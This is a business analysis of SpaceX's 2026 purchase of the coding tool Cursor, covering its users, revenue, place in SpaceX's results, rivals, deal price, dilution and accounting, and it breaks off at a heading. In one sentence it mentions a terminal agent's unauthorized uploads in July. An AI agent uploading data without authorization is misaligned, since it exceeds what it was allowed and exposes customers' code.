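Grok 4.7 was cheap but trailed the best coding models, so SpaceX needed another way to get programmers to try it. Cursor had more than a million users and tens of thousands of business customers, while companies had largely avoided Grok. By September 2026, Cursor's annualized revenue was about $4.6 billion. SpaceX had bought a large business, but there is much less evidence that owning it has helped SpaceX sell Grok to companies.

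### How many people and companies use Cursor

The counts of Cursor's users come from different months and don't all measure the same thing. 鲍, in *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, profiled the company for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn shortly before the June merger agreement. Miami Herald's *SpaceX acquires AI unicorn Cursor in $60 billion deal* passed on a total from the Wall Street Journal, and Generative AI Newsletter's *Elon’s coding deal has a space problem* gave a daily count the same week. The number of business customers comes from a research firm's blog post, Forrester's *Will Enterprises Ever Choose SpaceX’s Grok And Cursor?*

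| Measure | Figure | Date | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | More than 40,000 | 2024 | Cursor, as reported by 鲍 |
| Developers using it | Millions | End of 2025 | 鲍 |
| Users | More than 1 million | June 2026 | Wall Street Journal, as cited by Miami Herald |
| Developers opening it each day | More than 1 million | June 2026 | Generative AI Newsletter |
| Business customers | About 50,000 | Soon after the June agreement | Forrester |
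| Share of the Fortune 500 | About 60% | Shortly before the June agreement | 鲍 |

Cursor probably didn't shrink from "millions" of users to "more than 1 million" in six months. The larger count may include everyone who had tried the product, and the smaller one may include only people who used it regularly or paid. The figure of a million daily users is plausible but the least well supported, because it may just be the Journal's total with "every day" added.

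The Fortune 500 are the largest American companies by revenue, so 60% of them is about 300 companies. That number is a poor measure of how widely each company uses Cursor, because a bank with subscriptions for one team of ten counts the same as a bank with subscriptions for every programmer.

SpaceX already reached far more people than Cursor did, with about 550 million using X or Grok each month. Cursor's users were valuable because they or their employers were used to paying for AI.

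### The revenue figures

Published estimates of Cursor's annualized revenue in 2026 range from $2 billion to more than $4 billion. Growth explains part of the range, but two estimates from June also differ widely. Quiver Quantitative's *SpaceX to Acquire AI Coding Startup Cursor in $60 Billion Deal* gave about $2.6 billion, while Parameter, citing Forbes, reported that Cursor had recently passed $4 billion.

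SpaceX's results provide a better figure. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, reports that Cursor added $608 million in revenue between the closing on 14 August and 30 September. That is 48 days, counting both ends:

$608 million ÷ 48 = $12.7 million a day

$12.7 million × 365 = about $4.6 billion a year

| Period | Annualized revenue | Origin |
|---|---|---|
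| February | About $2 billion | The Decoder |
| Shortly before the June agreement | $2.7 billion | 鲍 |
| June | About $2.6 billion | Quiver Quantitative |
| June | More than $4 billion | Forbes, as cited by Parameter |
| 14 August to 30 September | About $4.6 billion | Calculated from SpaceX's results |

The last row is calculated from revenue that a public company recorded in its accounts, while the other rows are rates that the press attributed to Cursor, investors or unnamed people. Because the last row's figure is an average over seven weeks, Cursor's rate at the end of September was higher than that if the company was growing.

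The growth rates implied by the two June figures give some idea of which is closer to the truth. If Cursor went from $2 billion in mid-February to $2.6 billion in mid-June, it grew by about 7% a month, and then by about 23% a month to reach $4.6 billion by early September. If it reached $4 billion in June, it grew by about 19% a month until then and about 5% a month afterward. Steady growth throughout would have put it at about $3.3 billion in June, between the two figures.

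The two June figures could also measure different things. The lower one may cover only sales to businesses, while the higher one also includes individual subscribers. But bringing in the $1.4 billion difference would take nearly 6 million people on the $20-a-month Pro plan, which is hard to reconcile with the reported number of users. This explanation would hold only if many individuals paid for more expensive plans or extra use. Most likely the estimates also came from different weeks and counted contracts differently.

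Business customers must provide a large part of Cursor's revenue, because even a million people on the Pro plan would bring in only $240 million a year, about a twentieth of its annualized revenue. If the 50,000 business customers provided all of the revenue, they would pay an average of $92,000 a year each. The true average is lower, and a few very large customers probably pay many times more than the typical one.

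鲍 reports that some investors expected Cursor to pass $7 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. Reaching that level would require growth of about 12% a month from early September. At 5% a month, Cursor would finish the year at about $5.6 billion.

According to 鲍, Cursor's gross margin had been persistently negative, meaning the service cost more to provide than customers paid for it.

### Cursor's part in SpaceX's third-quarter results

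SpaceX's AI segment, now called "Super Intelligence", had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, according to Gerut. Cursor's $608 million was about 8% of that and about 4% of SpaceX's total revenue of $14.6 billion.

Most of the rest was rent from Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, a smaller AI developer, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The segment also includes Grok and X.

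The previous quarter's results allow a rough estimate of how the revenue divides. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the segment's $2.56 billion in the second quarter, before SpaceX owned Cursor. That leaves $0.96 billion for X, Grok and everything else. If those businesses earned about the same in the third quarter, the segment looks like this:

| Part of the AI segment | Third-quarter revenue | Share |
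|---|---|---|
| Leased computing power (the remainder) | About $6.0 billion | 79% |
| X, Grok and other business (assumed unchanged) | About $0.96 billion | 13% |
| Cursor, for 48 days | $0.61 billion | 8% |

Ehsan cautions that the segment's 830% growth in a year overstates how fast SpaceX's existing AI business grew, because it includes Cursor. The overstatement is small, since the segment would have grown by about 755% without Cursor.

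Cursor looks more important if revenue from renting out chips is excluded. At its rate since the closing, it would earn about $1.2 billion in a full quarter, more than X, Grok and the segment's other business earned together in the second quarter. In seven weeks, Cursor probably became SpaceX's largest source of AI revenue from software customers.

The AI segment also made an operating profit of $431 million, according to ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026), after losing $1.26 billion the quarter before. Rental income is a more likely cause than Cursor, because it grew by several billion dollars in the quarter, while Cursor brought in $608 million and had a history of negative margins.

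In August, SpaceX's finance chief told investors that the company could reach $100 billion in annualized revenue by December because of its cloud contracts and the pending purchase of Cursor, according to Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion* (2026). SpaceX's third-quarter revenue annualizes to about $58 billion. Even if Cursor doubled its September annualized revenue by December, it would supply only about $9 billion of the $100 billion, so the goal depends mostly on the cloud contracts.

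### Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot

The fairest revenue comparison between Cursor and its rivals is from early 2026, because figures for several products are available from around the same time. Claude Code had reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue by February, about $500 million more than Cursor. Codex was at $1 billion in January.

Cursor's September rate of $4.6 billion is far above all of these, but the Claude Code and Codex figures are seven or eight months older, with Claude Code's dating from February. Both products have had time to grow since then, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each released several stronger models, so the figures don't show that Cursor is in the lead.

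Cursor also keeps less of its revenue than its two rivals because it has to pay for outside models. If half of Cursor's revenue in February went to outside model companies, $1 billion of its $2 billion would be left for everything else, compared with Claude Code's $2.5 billion. The same spending can appear in both Cursor's revenue and Anthropic's, so adding the companies' figures would overstate the size of the market.

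GitHub Copilot resembles Cursor more closely than Claude Code or Codex does. It offers several companies' models, including Grok 4.5 since late July, and its owner, Microsoft, has long sold software to large companies. GitHub also stores the code of many programmers it hopes will buy Copilot. SpaceX could therefore sell Grok to businesses through Copilot without acquiring a company, but Microsoft would decide how prominently to show it and what to charge.

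User counts are harder to compare than revenue because one company may count everyone who has signed up, while another counts only the people who paid last month. A person who accepts a few completed lines a day also counts as one user, the same as a person who runs ten agents at once and costs a hundred times as much to serve. Developer surveys that let people name several tools have a similar weakness, since someone who hardly opens a tool still counts as a full user of it.

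*OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, concluded in September that no company had established a decisive lead. IDC sees the competition as between combinations of models and harnesses, which is a reasonable way to judge the products. On that view, Cursor's large revenue gives it a strong position in harnesses but does not show how good Grok is.

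### How a popular tool sells models

Cursor's history with Anthropic is the best evidence that a coding tool can bring a model company a lot of business. In Cursor's early days, its payments for Claude made up about 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an employee cited by 鲍. The figure comes from one unnamed person and covers a time when Anthropic was much smaller.

However, Cursor's users had good reason to choose Claude, which was excellent at writing code, so their choice doesn't show that Cursor could have steered them to a weaker model. SpaceX has several ways to try steering them.

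The simplest way for SpaceX to get more Cursor users onto Grok or Composer is through the default, because many people never change the model that a program starts with. SpaceX could have Cursor's Auto setting send more requests to those models, at least for routine work where the difference in quality is small. If Auto sends them too many, users may notice worse results and turn it off.

Semafor argues that rising prices for Claude Code give Grok an opening as the cheaper, more efficient choice. Cursor had some success with this approach before the purchase. 鲍 reports that a Cursor engineer described very positive reactions to Composer's speed and low price at a time when AI costs were straining engineering budgets. In its notice of the closing, Cursor promised customers "more capable models at lower cost".

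SpaceX could also bundle Grok, for example by including generous use of it in every subscription and charging extra for Claude. This would work much like a price cut, but users would see the included use as free. SpaceX announced no changes to plans or prices when it renamed the product on 30 November, according to Ehsan.

Companies may care more about having a single contract than about a small difference in price. Before a large company lets employees send its code to an outside service, its lawyers and security staff usually review the supplier. A company that has approved Cursor has already done much of this work, so trying Grok in Cursor takes less effort than signing a new agreement with xAI. It may still want to review xAI separately, especially after the terminal agent's unauthorized uploads in July.

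Finally, SpaceX keeps more of the money when a customer chooses Grok. Semafor points out that SpaceX could then collect both the subscription and the payment for the model. The example below uses September's list prices and the 100 agent jobs a month from earlier sections. It assumes that an employer pays $40 for each programmer's seat plus the list price of the models, and that running Grok costs SpaceX a third of Grok's list price.

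| Monthly amount per programmer | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Model use at list price | $180 | $450 | $86 |
| Employer's total bill | $220 | $490 | $126 |
| SpaceX's cost for the model | $180 | $450 | $29 |
| Left for SpaceX | $40 | $40 | $97 |

If the employer moves this programmer from GPT-5.6 Sol to Grok, it saves $94 a month and SpaceX has $57 more. Both gain at OpenAI's expense if Grok does the work about as well with about as many tokens.

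In this example, Cursor's revenue falls from $220 to $126 even though SpaceX is better off. Revenue growth is therefore an unreliable sign of whether the plan to sell Grok is working. A rise could mean that customers are using more Claude, and SpaceX has to pay most of that revenue to Anthropic.

The direct gain is also modest at Cursor's present size. If a million programmers all worked this heavily and switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to Grok, SpaceX would have about $690 million more a year, far less than the roughly $26 billion a year from its two largest leases at full rates. Distribution would be worth much more if programmers used many times more tokens, or if companies that first used Grok in Cursor then bought it for other work.

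Anthropic rents SpaceX's data centers for a fixed monthly fee, so additional requests to Claude don't increase the rent. This weakens Semafor's argument that the lease lets SpaceX benefit even when customers keep choosing Claude. Demand for Claude could still help SpaceX indirectly if it persuaded Anthropic to keep or extend the lease.

### From programmers to company-wide sales

Analysts who liked the deal saw Cursor as a way around Grok's weakness. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook argued, in comments to the Guardian that the Miami Herald repeated, that owning a tool professional developers trust would bring business revenue faster than building the best model. Gil Luria of the investment firm DA Davidson thought Grok needed a coding product that companies could use alongside Claude Code and Codex.

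Forrester agreed that access to customers was the biggest benefit of the purchase, but saw Cursor as only a first step toward wider sales to those companies. Programmers had brought Cursor into companies that SpaceX's own salespeople would have struggled to enter. But a programmer who likes an editor can't usually commit the company to a new system for customer service or finance. Executives make those decisions, and suppliers win them over through account managers, technical staff and partners who know the customer's business.

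Cursor's size supports this view. 鲍 puts its staff at 700, so it had about 71 business customers per employee, counting engineers, and can't have given most of them much personal attention. It must have grown largely because people signed up on their own and then persuaded colleagues or managers. That is a cheap way to sell a $20 tool, but it works poorly for selling a system to a whole company.

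Cursor also lacks the broader system a company would need to run agents in, say, purchasing or support. Forrester distinguishes between tools for building agents and the systems that run them reliably across a company, with controls on what each agent may do and records of what it did. Cursor is good for building software, and its cloud agents can work without supervision, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a head start on systems for running agents across a company.

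Forrester also questioned whether SpaceX wanted corporate customers, given its interest in consumers, governments and space. SpaceX's plan for a specialized sales force is fairly good evidence that it does. Forrester's worry about commitment is harder to dismiss, because companies sign contracts for several years and xAI had just lost the last of Musk's co-founders. The $60 billion purchase shows that SpaceX was serious about business software in June, but customers also need to believe that its commitment will last until 2030.

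By September, Grok showed some sign of gaining ground in Cursor. IDC reported that Grok 4.6 had won "meaningful adoption" there in the three weeks since its release. It said programmers were using the model to write, debug and analyze code, and for long agent tasks, and it thought the industry underestimated the model. This is encouraging for SpaceX, but IDC didn't say what share of requests or spending went to Grok. Some of the use may have come from curiosity or the model's low price, and three weeks is too short to tell whether people kept using it.

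Programmers' use of Grok inside Cursor doesn't mean their companies have chosen it for general work. In its October report, KSL described SpaceX's own AI software as still overshadowed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The segment's revenue doesn't show how many businesses have bought Grok, because it also includes revenue from X and Cursor and several billion dollars of rent.

### How easily customers can leave

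SpaceX's plan depends on Cursor's users staying long enough to try Grok, but programmers who readily switched to Cursor could switch again. Cursor launched in March 2023 and passed $1 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2025, partly by attracting people who had used VS Code for years.

After Claude Code became popular, many developers posted on social media that they had canceled Cursor and switched to Anthropic's product, 鲍 reports. These posts show that switching was easy, but they are poor evidence of how many people left, since people who stay rarely announce it.

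Cursor's revenue more than doubled between February and September, so new customers and heavier use outweighed the losses. But a company can report record revenue while losing many customers, if it keeps finding new ones. At a loss of 5% a month, 46% of the customers it had in January are gone a year later. Cursor's growth could also have come largely from existing customers who ran more agents. The retention rate, the share of last year's customers who still pay, would distinguish these possibilities much better than total revenue does.

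Programmers can also use Cursor without giving it most of their work. They can run Claude Code or Codex beside it and use Cursor mainly to read and edit the results. They still count as daily users of Cursor, but Anthropic or OpenAI gets paid for the agent's work, and SpaceX has little chance to sell them Grok.

Companies would find it harder to leave Cursor than individuals would. Teams can call Cursor's agents from Slack, GitHub and the work-tracking programs Linear and Jira. According to Ehsan, these teams will have to type "@Build" instead of "@Cursor" from 7 December, but their automated scripts will keep working. A company that left would have to replace these connections, move its standing instructions for agents to another tool and retrain its staff. That would take only weeks, so it gives SpaceX some time to improve Grok but won't keep a customer who is unhappy with the product.

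Promoting Grok too hard could drive users away from Cursor. Ehsan notes that developers may already see the Grok name as a sign that SpaceX wants to lock them in. Each method of promoting Grok makes Cursor a little less like the neutral product they chose. Lower prices for Grok carry the least risk, because users who prefer Claude can ignore them. A default that users can't easily change, or a high surcharge on Claude, would give them a reason to switch to Claude Code.

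## The price and how SpaceX paid it

SpaceX fixed the price of Cursor in April, decided to buy in June and paid in August. Over those four months, Cursor's revenue grew quickly, while SpaceX's shares began trading, rose sharply and then fell by almost half. The dollar price stayed at $60 billion, but the number of shares needed to pay it changed greatly.

### The April option

Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* reports that Anysphere granted SpaceX an exclusive call option, a right to buy the company at a set price, on 19 April, along with the computing agreement. SpaceX could buy Anysphere for $60 billion later in 2026 or pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work.

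The $10 billion consisted of the $8.5 billion services fee described earlier and a $1.5 billion termination fee, which Fortune (2026) noted in the prospectus. SpaceX would have paid in cash, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026).

SpaceX owed its $10 billion fee only if it didn't buy Cursor, which pushed it toward buying. An ordinary option doesn't have this effect, because its holder pays at the start and loses that money whether or not it buys. If SpaceX had decided in June that Cursor was worth $55 billion, buying would have meant overpaying by $5 billion, but walking away would have cost $10 billion. SpaceX would get the benefit of the joint work either way, so the break-even value was $50 billion. Below that, walking away would have been cheaper.

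Cursor was also negotiating a funding round at roughly that valuation in April. PitchBook described the $60 billion as the price of that round plus a $10 billion premium to ensure the joint training worked. It considered Cursor the clear winner whichever way SpaceX decided.

### What SpaceX gained by waiting

Waiting gave SpaceX time to see how well the two teams worked together, how fast Cursor was growing and what investors would pay for SpaceX's shares. SpaceX seems to have needed little of that time. Bloomberg reported on 19 May, only four weeks after the announcement, that SpaceX expected to go ahead with the purchase. Musk had not yet said that xAI's new base model had finished training, and SpaceX can have had only early results from the joint training by then.

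The stock market debut was probably the more important reason to wait. Before SpaceX listed on 12 June, its shares had no daily market price, so the two sides would have had to agree on what they were worth. Afterwards, they could use the market price, and Cursor's investors would receive shares they could eventually sell on an exchange.

PitchBook pointed out that waiting and keeping the timing vague also let SpaceX omit details about Cursor from its prospectus. The prospectus included a few figures from Cursor's balance sheet, but Tully (2026) noted in *A single new sentence in SpaceX’s amended IPO filing* that Cursor's profits were not public. People who bought SpaceX shares at the debut therefore knew that a $60 billion purchase was likely, but not whether Cursor made money.

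### The merger agreement and the regulators

SpaceX exercised the option before it signed the merger agreement, which it disclosed on 16 June. *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals* (Soni and Sophia, 2026) reports that SpaceX would pay entirely in stock and use none of the money from its share sale. SpaceX would owe Cursor $10 billion if the deal collapsed in certain circumstances, but only $4 billion if antitrust problems stopped it. Cursor therefore had less protection against regulators' objections, which SpaceX couldn't control, than against SpaceX backing out.

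The agreement set the price in dollars. SpaceX would calculate the number of shares Cursor's owners received from the stock's volume-weighted average price over the seven trading days before closing. SpaceX's existing shareholders therefore bore the risk of changes in the share price until closing, and Cursor's owners bore it afterward. Companies can instead fix the number of shares at signing, in which case the sellers gain or lose as the buyer's stock moves from then on.

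In early August the deal still needed regulatory approvals, but Cursor told its staff that the closing could come by the end of the following week (Kay, *Cursor Maps Out Branding, Other Changes as SpaceX Acquisition Nears*). On 12 August *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Platform* (SatNews, 2026) reported that the last procedures were under way. The deal closed on 14 August, 59 days after SpaceX disclosed the agreement.

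In the United States, companies must notify the antitrust agencies of a large merger and then wait, usually for 30 days. An in-depth investigation typically adds many months, so the agencies probably conducted a brief one or none at all. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the closing and mentions no conditions from regulators. That fits the market, where xAI had a weak coding product and Cursor faced several larger companies. It would have been hard to argue that combining the two left programmers without alternatives.

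### Was a high share price a bargain?

When a company pays in new shares, its existing shareholders own a smaller part of it afterward, which is called dilution. The investor Bill Ackman argued on X in June that SpaceX's high valuation made the purchase much cheaper in terms of dilution. SpaceX's shares were at $211.27 that morning, 56% above the price in the June share sale.

The table shows how many shares $60 billion would buy at different prices. The last column is the part of SpaceX that Cursor's owners and staff would hold, based on the 13.18 billion shares that existed in late July.

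| SpaceX share price | When | Shares for $60 billion | Stake in SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| $211.27 | 16 June, early trading | 284 million | 2.1% |
| $135.00 | June share sale | 444 million | 3.3% |
| $125.33 | 4 August, close | 479 million | 3.5% |
| $108.27 | 5 August, close | 554 million | 4.0% |

Ackman's arithmetic was right for 16 June, but SpaceX didn't pay at that day's price. By early August its shares had fallen below $135. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* attributes the fall to worries about an AI bubble, particularly about whether spending on data centers would pay off. The shares rose to $125.33 on 4 August as investors waited for SpaceX's results, then closed at $108.27 the next day, according to The Primer Desk (2026). If a single day's price had determined how many shares SpaceX paid, that fall would have added 75 million shares.

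The seven-day average reduced the effect of such swings. If the closing day didn't count, the period ran from 5 to 13 August, starting with the low closing price. The shares recovered quickly, and International Business Times' *SpaceX Stock Surges After Share Unlock Puts Investors to the Test* (2026) reported them near $135 again on 7 August.

In the end, each Anysphere share became 9.7142 SpaceX shares, as Ehsan reports. Nordqvist gives the totals from SpaceX's closing filing:

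| What Cursor's owners and staff held | SpaceX shares |
|---|---|
| Anysphere stock | 389.3 million |
| Vested stock units | 1.8 million |
| Unvested stock units | About 29.1 million |
| Options | About 44.4 million |
| Total | About 464.5 million |

A stock unit is a promise of a share that vests, or becomes the employee's to keep, after a certain period of work. An employee option is a right to buy a share at a set price. At the closing, SpaceX allocated only the shares in the first two rows, about 391 million. It converted the rest into SpaceX awards that may become shares later. The $60 billion is a "fully diluted" value, meaning it covers all four rows.

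Dividing $60 billion by the total number of shares gives an average price of about $129. The true average was probably a little higher, because employees have to pay to exercise their options. SpaceX committed about 64% more shares than the 284 million it would have needed at the price on the morning Ackman wrote. If it had fixed the number at 284 million in June, those shares would have been worth about $37 billion at $129 each, and Cursor's owners would have borne the loss.

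SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter reports 13.58 billion shares in mid-October. The 391 million shares are 2.9% of that total, and the stake would rise to about 3.4% if all the units and options became shares. Tully's estimate of 3.5%, made before the debut, proved a better guide than the June price.

Musk gave up even less control than ownership because Cursor's owners received Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. The new shares have about 0.6% of the votes.

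A more basic limit to Ackman's argument is that paying in stock was a bargain only if the market overvalued SpaceX. When its share price is high, a buyer hands over fewer shares, but each is a claim on a company that investors value more highly. If SpaceX's shares were worth what they traded for, paying with $60 billion of them cost as much as $60 billion in cash.

Morningstar's *SpaceX* argues that SpaceX's shares were overvalued and puts their fair value at $62 each. By that estimate, 284 million shares would have cost SpaceX's owners $17.6 billion, and the 464.5 million it committed cost them $28.8 billion. On those figures, Ackman had a point, since SpaceX got Cursor for less than half the stated price, though the fall in its share price added $11 billion to the cost. Tully saw a danger in paying with "vastly overvalued shares", because it can tempt a company to buy businesses that are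 themselves very expensive.

Morningstar judged the deal roughly neutral for shareholders. It lowered its main estimate of SpaceX's value from $63 to $62 a share but raised its best-case estimate from $154 to $169. On that view, Cursor adds little value unless SpaceX's AI business does very well.

### Why the accounts don't show $60 billion

According to Ehsan, SpaceX recorded a purchase price of $42.5 billion for Cursor, plus $23.4 billion in stock awards tied to employees' future service. Together, these total $65.9 billion.

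American accounting rules distinguish between buying a company and paying its staff. Whatever SpaceX gave people for their ownership of Cursor is part of the purchase price. Stock that people receive only if they keep working at SpaceX is pay, and SpaceX records it as an expense over the years they earn it.

The unvested units and options can't account for all $23.4 billion, because at $129 a share they were worth at most about $9.5 billion. The 391 million shares allocated at the closing were worth about $50.5 billion, $8 billion more than the recorded purchase price, so some of the stock that people already owned probably counts as future pay too. The "Revest Agreements" that Benzinga found in the merger filing would explain this. Some shareholders who worked for Cursor made these agreements with the two companies before the signing. Such agreements usually require people to stay at the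 company to earn back part of their own stock.

There are several possible reasons why the total is $5.9 billion above the agreed price:

- The rules value shares on the day a deal closes, while the $60 billion used a seven-day average. A price of about $142 on 14 August would explain the whole difference. This is plausible, since the averaging period began with a close of $108.27 and the shares were rising.
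- Accountants value an option partly by the chance that the stock will rise before the employee uses it. This can make it worth more than the difference between today's share price and the price the employee would pay.
- SpaceX may have promised Cursor's staff new awards on top of the $60 billion.

The first reason is probably the most important, but this is an inference from the share counts and prices. Giving either $42.5 billion or the sum of the two figures as the price would be misleading. The $42.5 billion leaves out stock that SpaceX had to promise to get the deal done, while the sum includes stock that employees will lose if they leave early.

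More than a third of the $65.9 billion is in awards that depend on employees staying, which fits the view that SpaceX was buying a team as well as a product. The awards average $33 million for each of the 700 employees Cursor had around June, although the founders presumably hold a large part. If the awards vest evenly over four years, a common period, SpaceX will record an expense of almost $5.9 billion a year, more than Cursor's annualized revenue of $4.6 billion after the closing. The awards use no cash, but they dilute shareholders.

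SpaceX expected to record most of the purchase price as goodwill, the part that exceeds the value of Cursor's identifiable net assets. At the end of January, Cursor had $3.1 billion in assets, including $2.7 billion in cash, and about $550 million in liabilities. Its net assets of about $2.55 billion were 6% of the $42.5 billion price. Accountants will also value its software and customer contracts, but goodwill will still be large. If Cursor does badly, SpaceX will have to write off some of the goodwill as a loss.

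### The price compared with revenue

Investors often value a young software company by dividing its price by its annualized revenue, because it has little or no profit. The multiples below use the revenue figures from the previous section.

| Date | Price or valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, funding round | $29.3 billion | About $1 billion | 29 |
| April 2026, round under discussion | $50 billion | $2 billion | 25 |
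| April, SpaceX's option | $60 billion | $2 billion | 30 |
| June, lower revenue estimate | $60 billion | $2.6 billion | 23 |
| June, higher revenue estimate | $60 billion | $4 billion | 15 |
| After the closing | $60 billion | $4.6 billion | 13 |

The revenue in the first row is from the end of 2025, so the multiple in November was probably higher. In *Why SpaceX is desperate to own Cursor before year-end*, Kumar (2026) cites the rise from $29.3 billion to $50 billion as a reason for investors to be optimistic about the deal. SpaceX's price was about twice the first figure and 20% above the second. A 20% premium is modest for control of a company, but the $50 billion round never closed, so that price was still under negotiation and no investor had paid it.

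The option helped SpaceX because it locked in a price of $60 billion when that was 30 times Cursor's revenue, and that revenue then grew. At April's multiple of 25, Cursor would have been worth $65 billion in June on the lower revenue estimate and $100 billion on the higher one. PitchBook thought even 30 times revenue was "rich but not irrational" for a tool that companies were buying in large numbers.

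These multiples make Cursor look better than it should in one respect, because they ignore how much of its revenue a company keeps. A typical software company keeps most of what its customers pay, but Cursor had to pay much of its revenue to model suppliers.

SpaceX's own shares were more expensive by the same measure. At the close on 30 November, the company was worth about $1.87 trillion, or 32 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Its shareholders gave up at most 3.4% of the company for a business that would supply nearly 8% of its revenue if Cursor's rate after the closing held for a full quarter. That is a good exchange if a dollar of Cursor's revenue is worth at least half as much as a dollar from the rest of SpaceX. This is hard to judge because Starlink has healthy profits and Cursor's current margin isn't public.

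### Rockets and satellites or AI

PitchBook's main objection in April was that xAI kept absorbing money with no clear path to matching its competitors. xAI had spent $13 billion on chips and data centers in 2025, and in early March the combined company paid down about $17.5 billion of its debt. The Cursor deal committed SpaceX to another $10 billion to $60 billion. PitchBook asked whether that money would be better spent on Starship, the company's largest rocket, and Starlink, which had "demonstrated momentum and clear unit economics". It valued SpaceX's rockets and satellites at about $1.5 trillion and attributed most of the rest of the expected share price to a story about AI.

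The Primer Desk's figures for the second quarter support part of this. Only Starlink's division made an operating profit, of $1.66 billion. The AI division lost money and accounted for $15.8 billion of the company's $18.4 billion in capital spending, or 86%. On 5 August the stock market valued all of SpaceX at about $1.44 trillion, less than PitchBook's figure for the rockets and satellites alone. Investors either valued those businesses lower than PitchBook did or expected AI to reduce the company's worth.

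Supporters could reply that the purchase took almost no cash from anything else. SpaceX paid in stock, apart from small sums in place of fractional shares, and received Cursor's remaining cash. It also had about $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said this gave SpaceX "substantial capacity" to invest in Starship, Starlink and AI together, according to Axios. Matt Britzman of the investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown told Reuters that the deal was positive because Cursor had built impressive coding models for their cost. SpaceX had told investors that AI was by far its largest market, although its estimate of that market is weak evidence, as discussed earlier.

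Paying in stock doesn't fully answer PitchBook's objection, because SpaceX could have sold the same shares to investors and spent the proceeds on rockets. The space division spent $1.08 billion on research and development in the second quarter, mostly for Starship. At that rate, $60 billion would pay for nearly 14 years of work. However, selling that many more shares so soon after a record debut would probably have lowered the share price. Starship also showed little sign of being short of money. SpaceX had $100 billion available, so Starship's progress more likely depended on engineering and test flights, which more money can speed up only so much.

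PitchBook's objection is therefore stronger against the data centers than against Cursor. SpaceX pays for chips and buildings in cash, and its capital spending on AI in the second quarter was nearly six times the cash Cursor held in January. SpaceX's cash and cash equivalents fell from $93.5 billion at the end of June to $51.3 billion at the end of September, though it may have moved some of that money into securities. The Cursor purchase hardly contributed to the fall. If SpaceX ever has to choose between Starship and AI, the cost of building computing power is a more likely cause than the shares it gave Cursor's owners.

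## Rivals' models inside a SpaceX product

Many programmers chose Cursor because it offered every leading model. SpaceX bought it to compete with the companies that make most of those models. Those companies then had to decide whether to keep supplying a competitor, and SpaceX had to decide whether to keep offering their models. So far, Cursor still offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI announced in August that it would withdraw its models, but on 2 December it agreed to stay.

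### What the choice is worth

In a July WIRED article, *Can Cursor Remain a Platform for OpenAI and Anthropic's Models Inside SpaceX?*, Zeff (2026) explains that Cursor could offer customers whichever model was best or cheapest at the time. The best model changes often and depends on the job. In Artificial Analysis' summer comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 on software engineering tasks, while Opus 5 did better at the command line. A Cursor user could use both models without learning a second tool.

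Even xAI's engineers used a rival's model, Claude, through Cursor until Anthropic found out and blocked them in January 2026, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026). An xAI co-founder told staff that they would be less productive for a while and that xAI would speed up work on its own coding models.

Large companies also value having a choice of models. Eno Reyes, the technology chief of Factory, a smaller competitor of Cursor, told Zeff that the Fortune 500 companies he speaks with want to avoid depending on one AI lab. Reyes has an interest in saying this because Factory sells that independence, but PitchBook also called model choice Cursor's "strongest moat", or best protection against competitors. That protection is weaker than this suggests, because GitHub Copilot also offers several companies' models.

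From the start, analysts worried that Cursor users could lose this choice of models. In April, some urged corporate technology chiefs to demand contract clauses covering a change of owner, according to daily.dev's *SpaceX secures option to acquire AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*. Gartner raised similar questions about model choice in June in *SpaceX’s Cursor Acquisition Gives Its Enterprise AI Ambitions a Launch Vehicle* (2026).

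### What each side stood to gain

| | Reasons to keep rivals' models in Cursor | Reasons to remove them |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Keeps customers who prefer Claude or GPT | Earns more when customers use Grok |
| OpenAI | Sells to programmers who don't use Codex | Could move users to Codex and keep its outputs away from xAI |
| Anthropic | Sells to programmers who don't use Claude Code, and stays on good terms with a supplier of computing power | Could move users to Claude Code and keep its outputs away from xAI |
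| Developers | Can pick a model for each job | Few, although a harness designed for one model may work better with it |

Removing rivals' models makes sense for SpaceX only if many users would accept Grok but won't try it while they have an alternative. In the earlier example of a corporate customer, SpaceX kept $97 a month from a programmer who used Grok and $40 from one who used GPT-5.6 Sol. If it removed GPT, it would earn more only if over 41% of the programmers using GPT accepted Grok instead of leaving ($40 ÷ $97). But it could also keep offering GPT and attract the same people with Grok's lower price, while still earning $40 from everyone else.

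OpenAI and Anthropic each counted Cursor among their largest customers and featured it in their marketing, Zeff reports. Both also wanted Cursor's users as direct customers. The companies' $200-a-month subscriptions could provide well over $1,000 of model use, so a heavy user might bring them more money through Cursor, which paid by the token. But when someone is a direct customer, OpenAI can learn from their sessions, sell them other products and stop worrying about what Cursor's owner does with the outputs.

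OpenAI had closer ties to Cursor than most suppliers have to a customer. Its executives had once held preliminary talks about buying the company, and its startup fund was one of Cursor's first investors. The fund stood to make a large profit in SpaceX stock. But OpenAI says it is not an investor in the fund, which raised its money from Microsoft and other outside parties. The profit therefore gave OpenAI little direct reason to keep supplying Cursor.

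### OpenAI's notice

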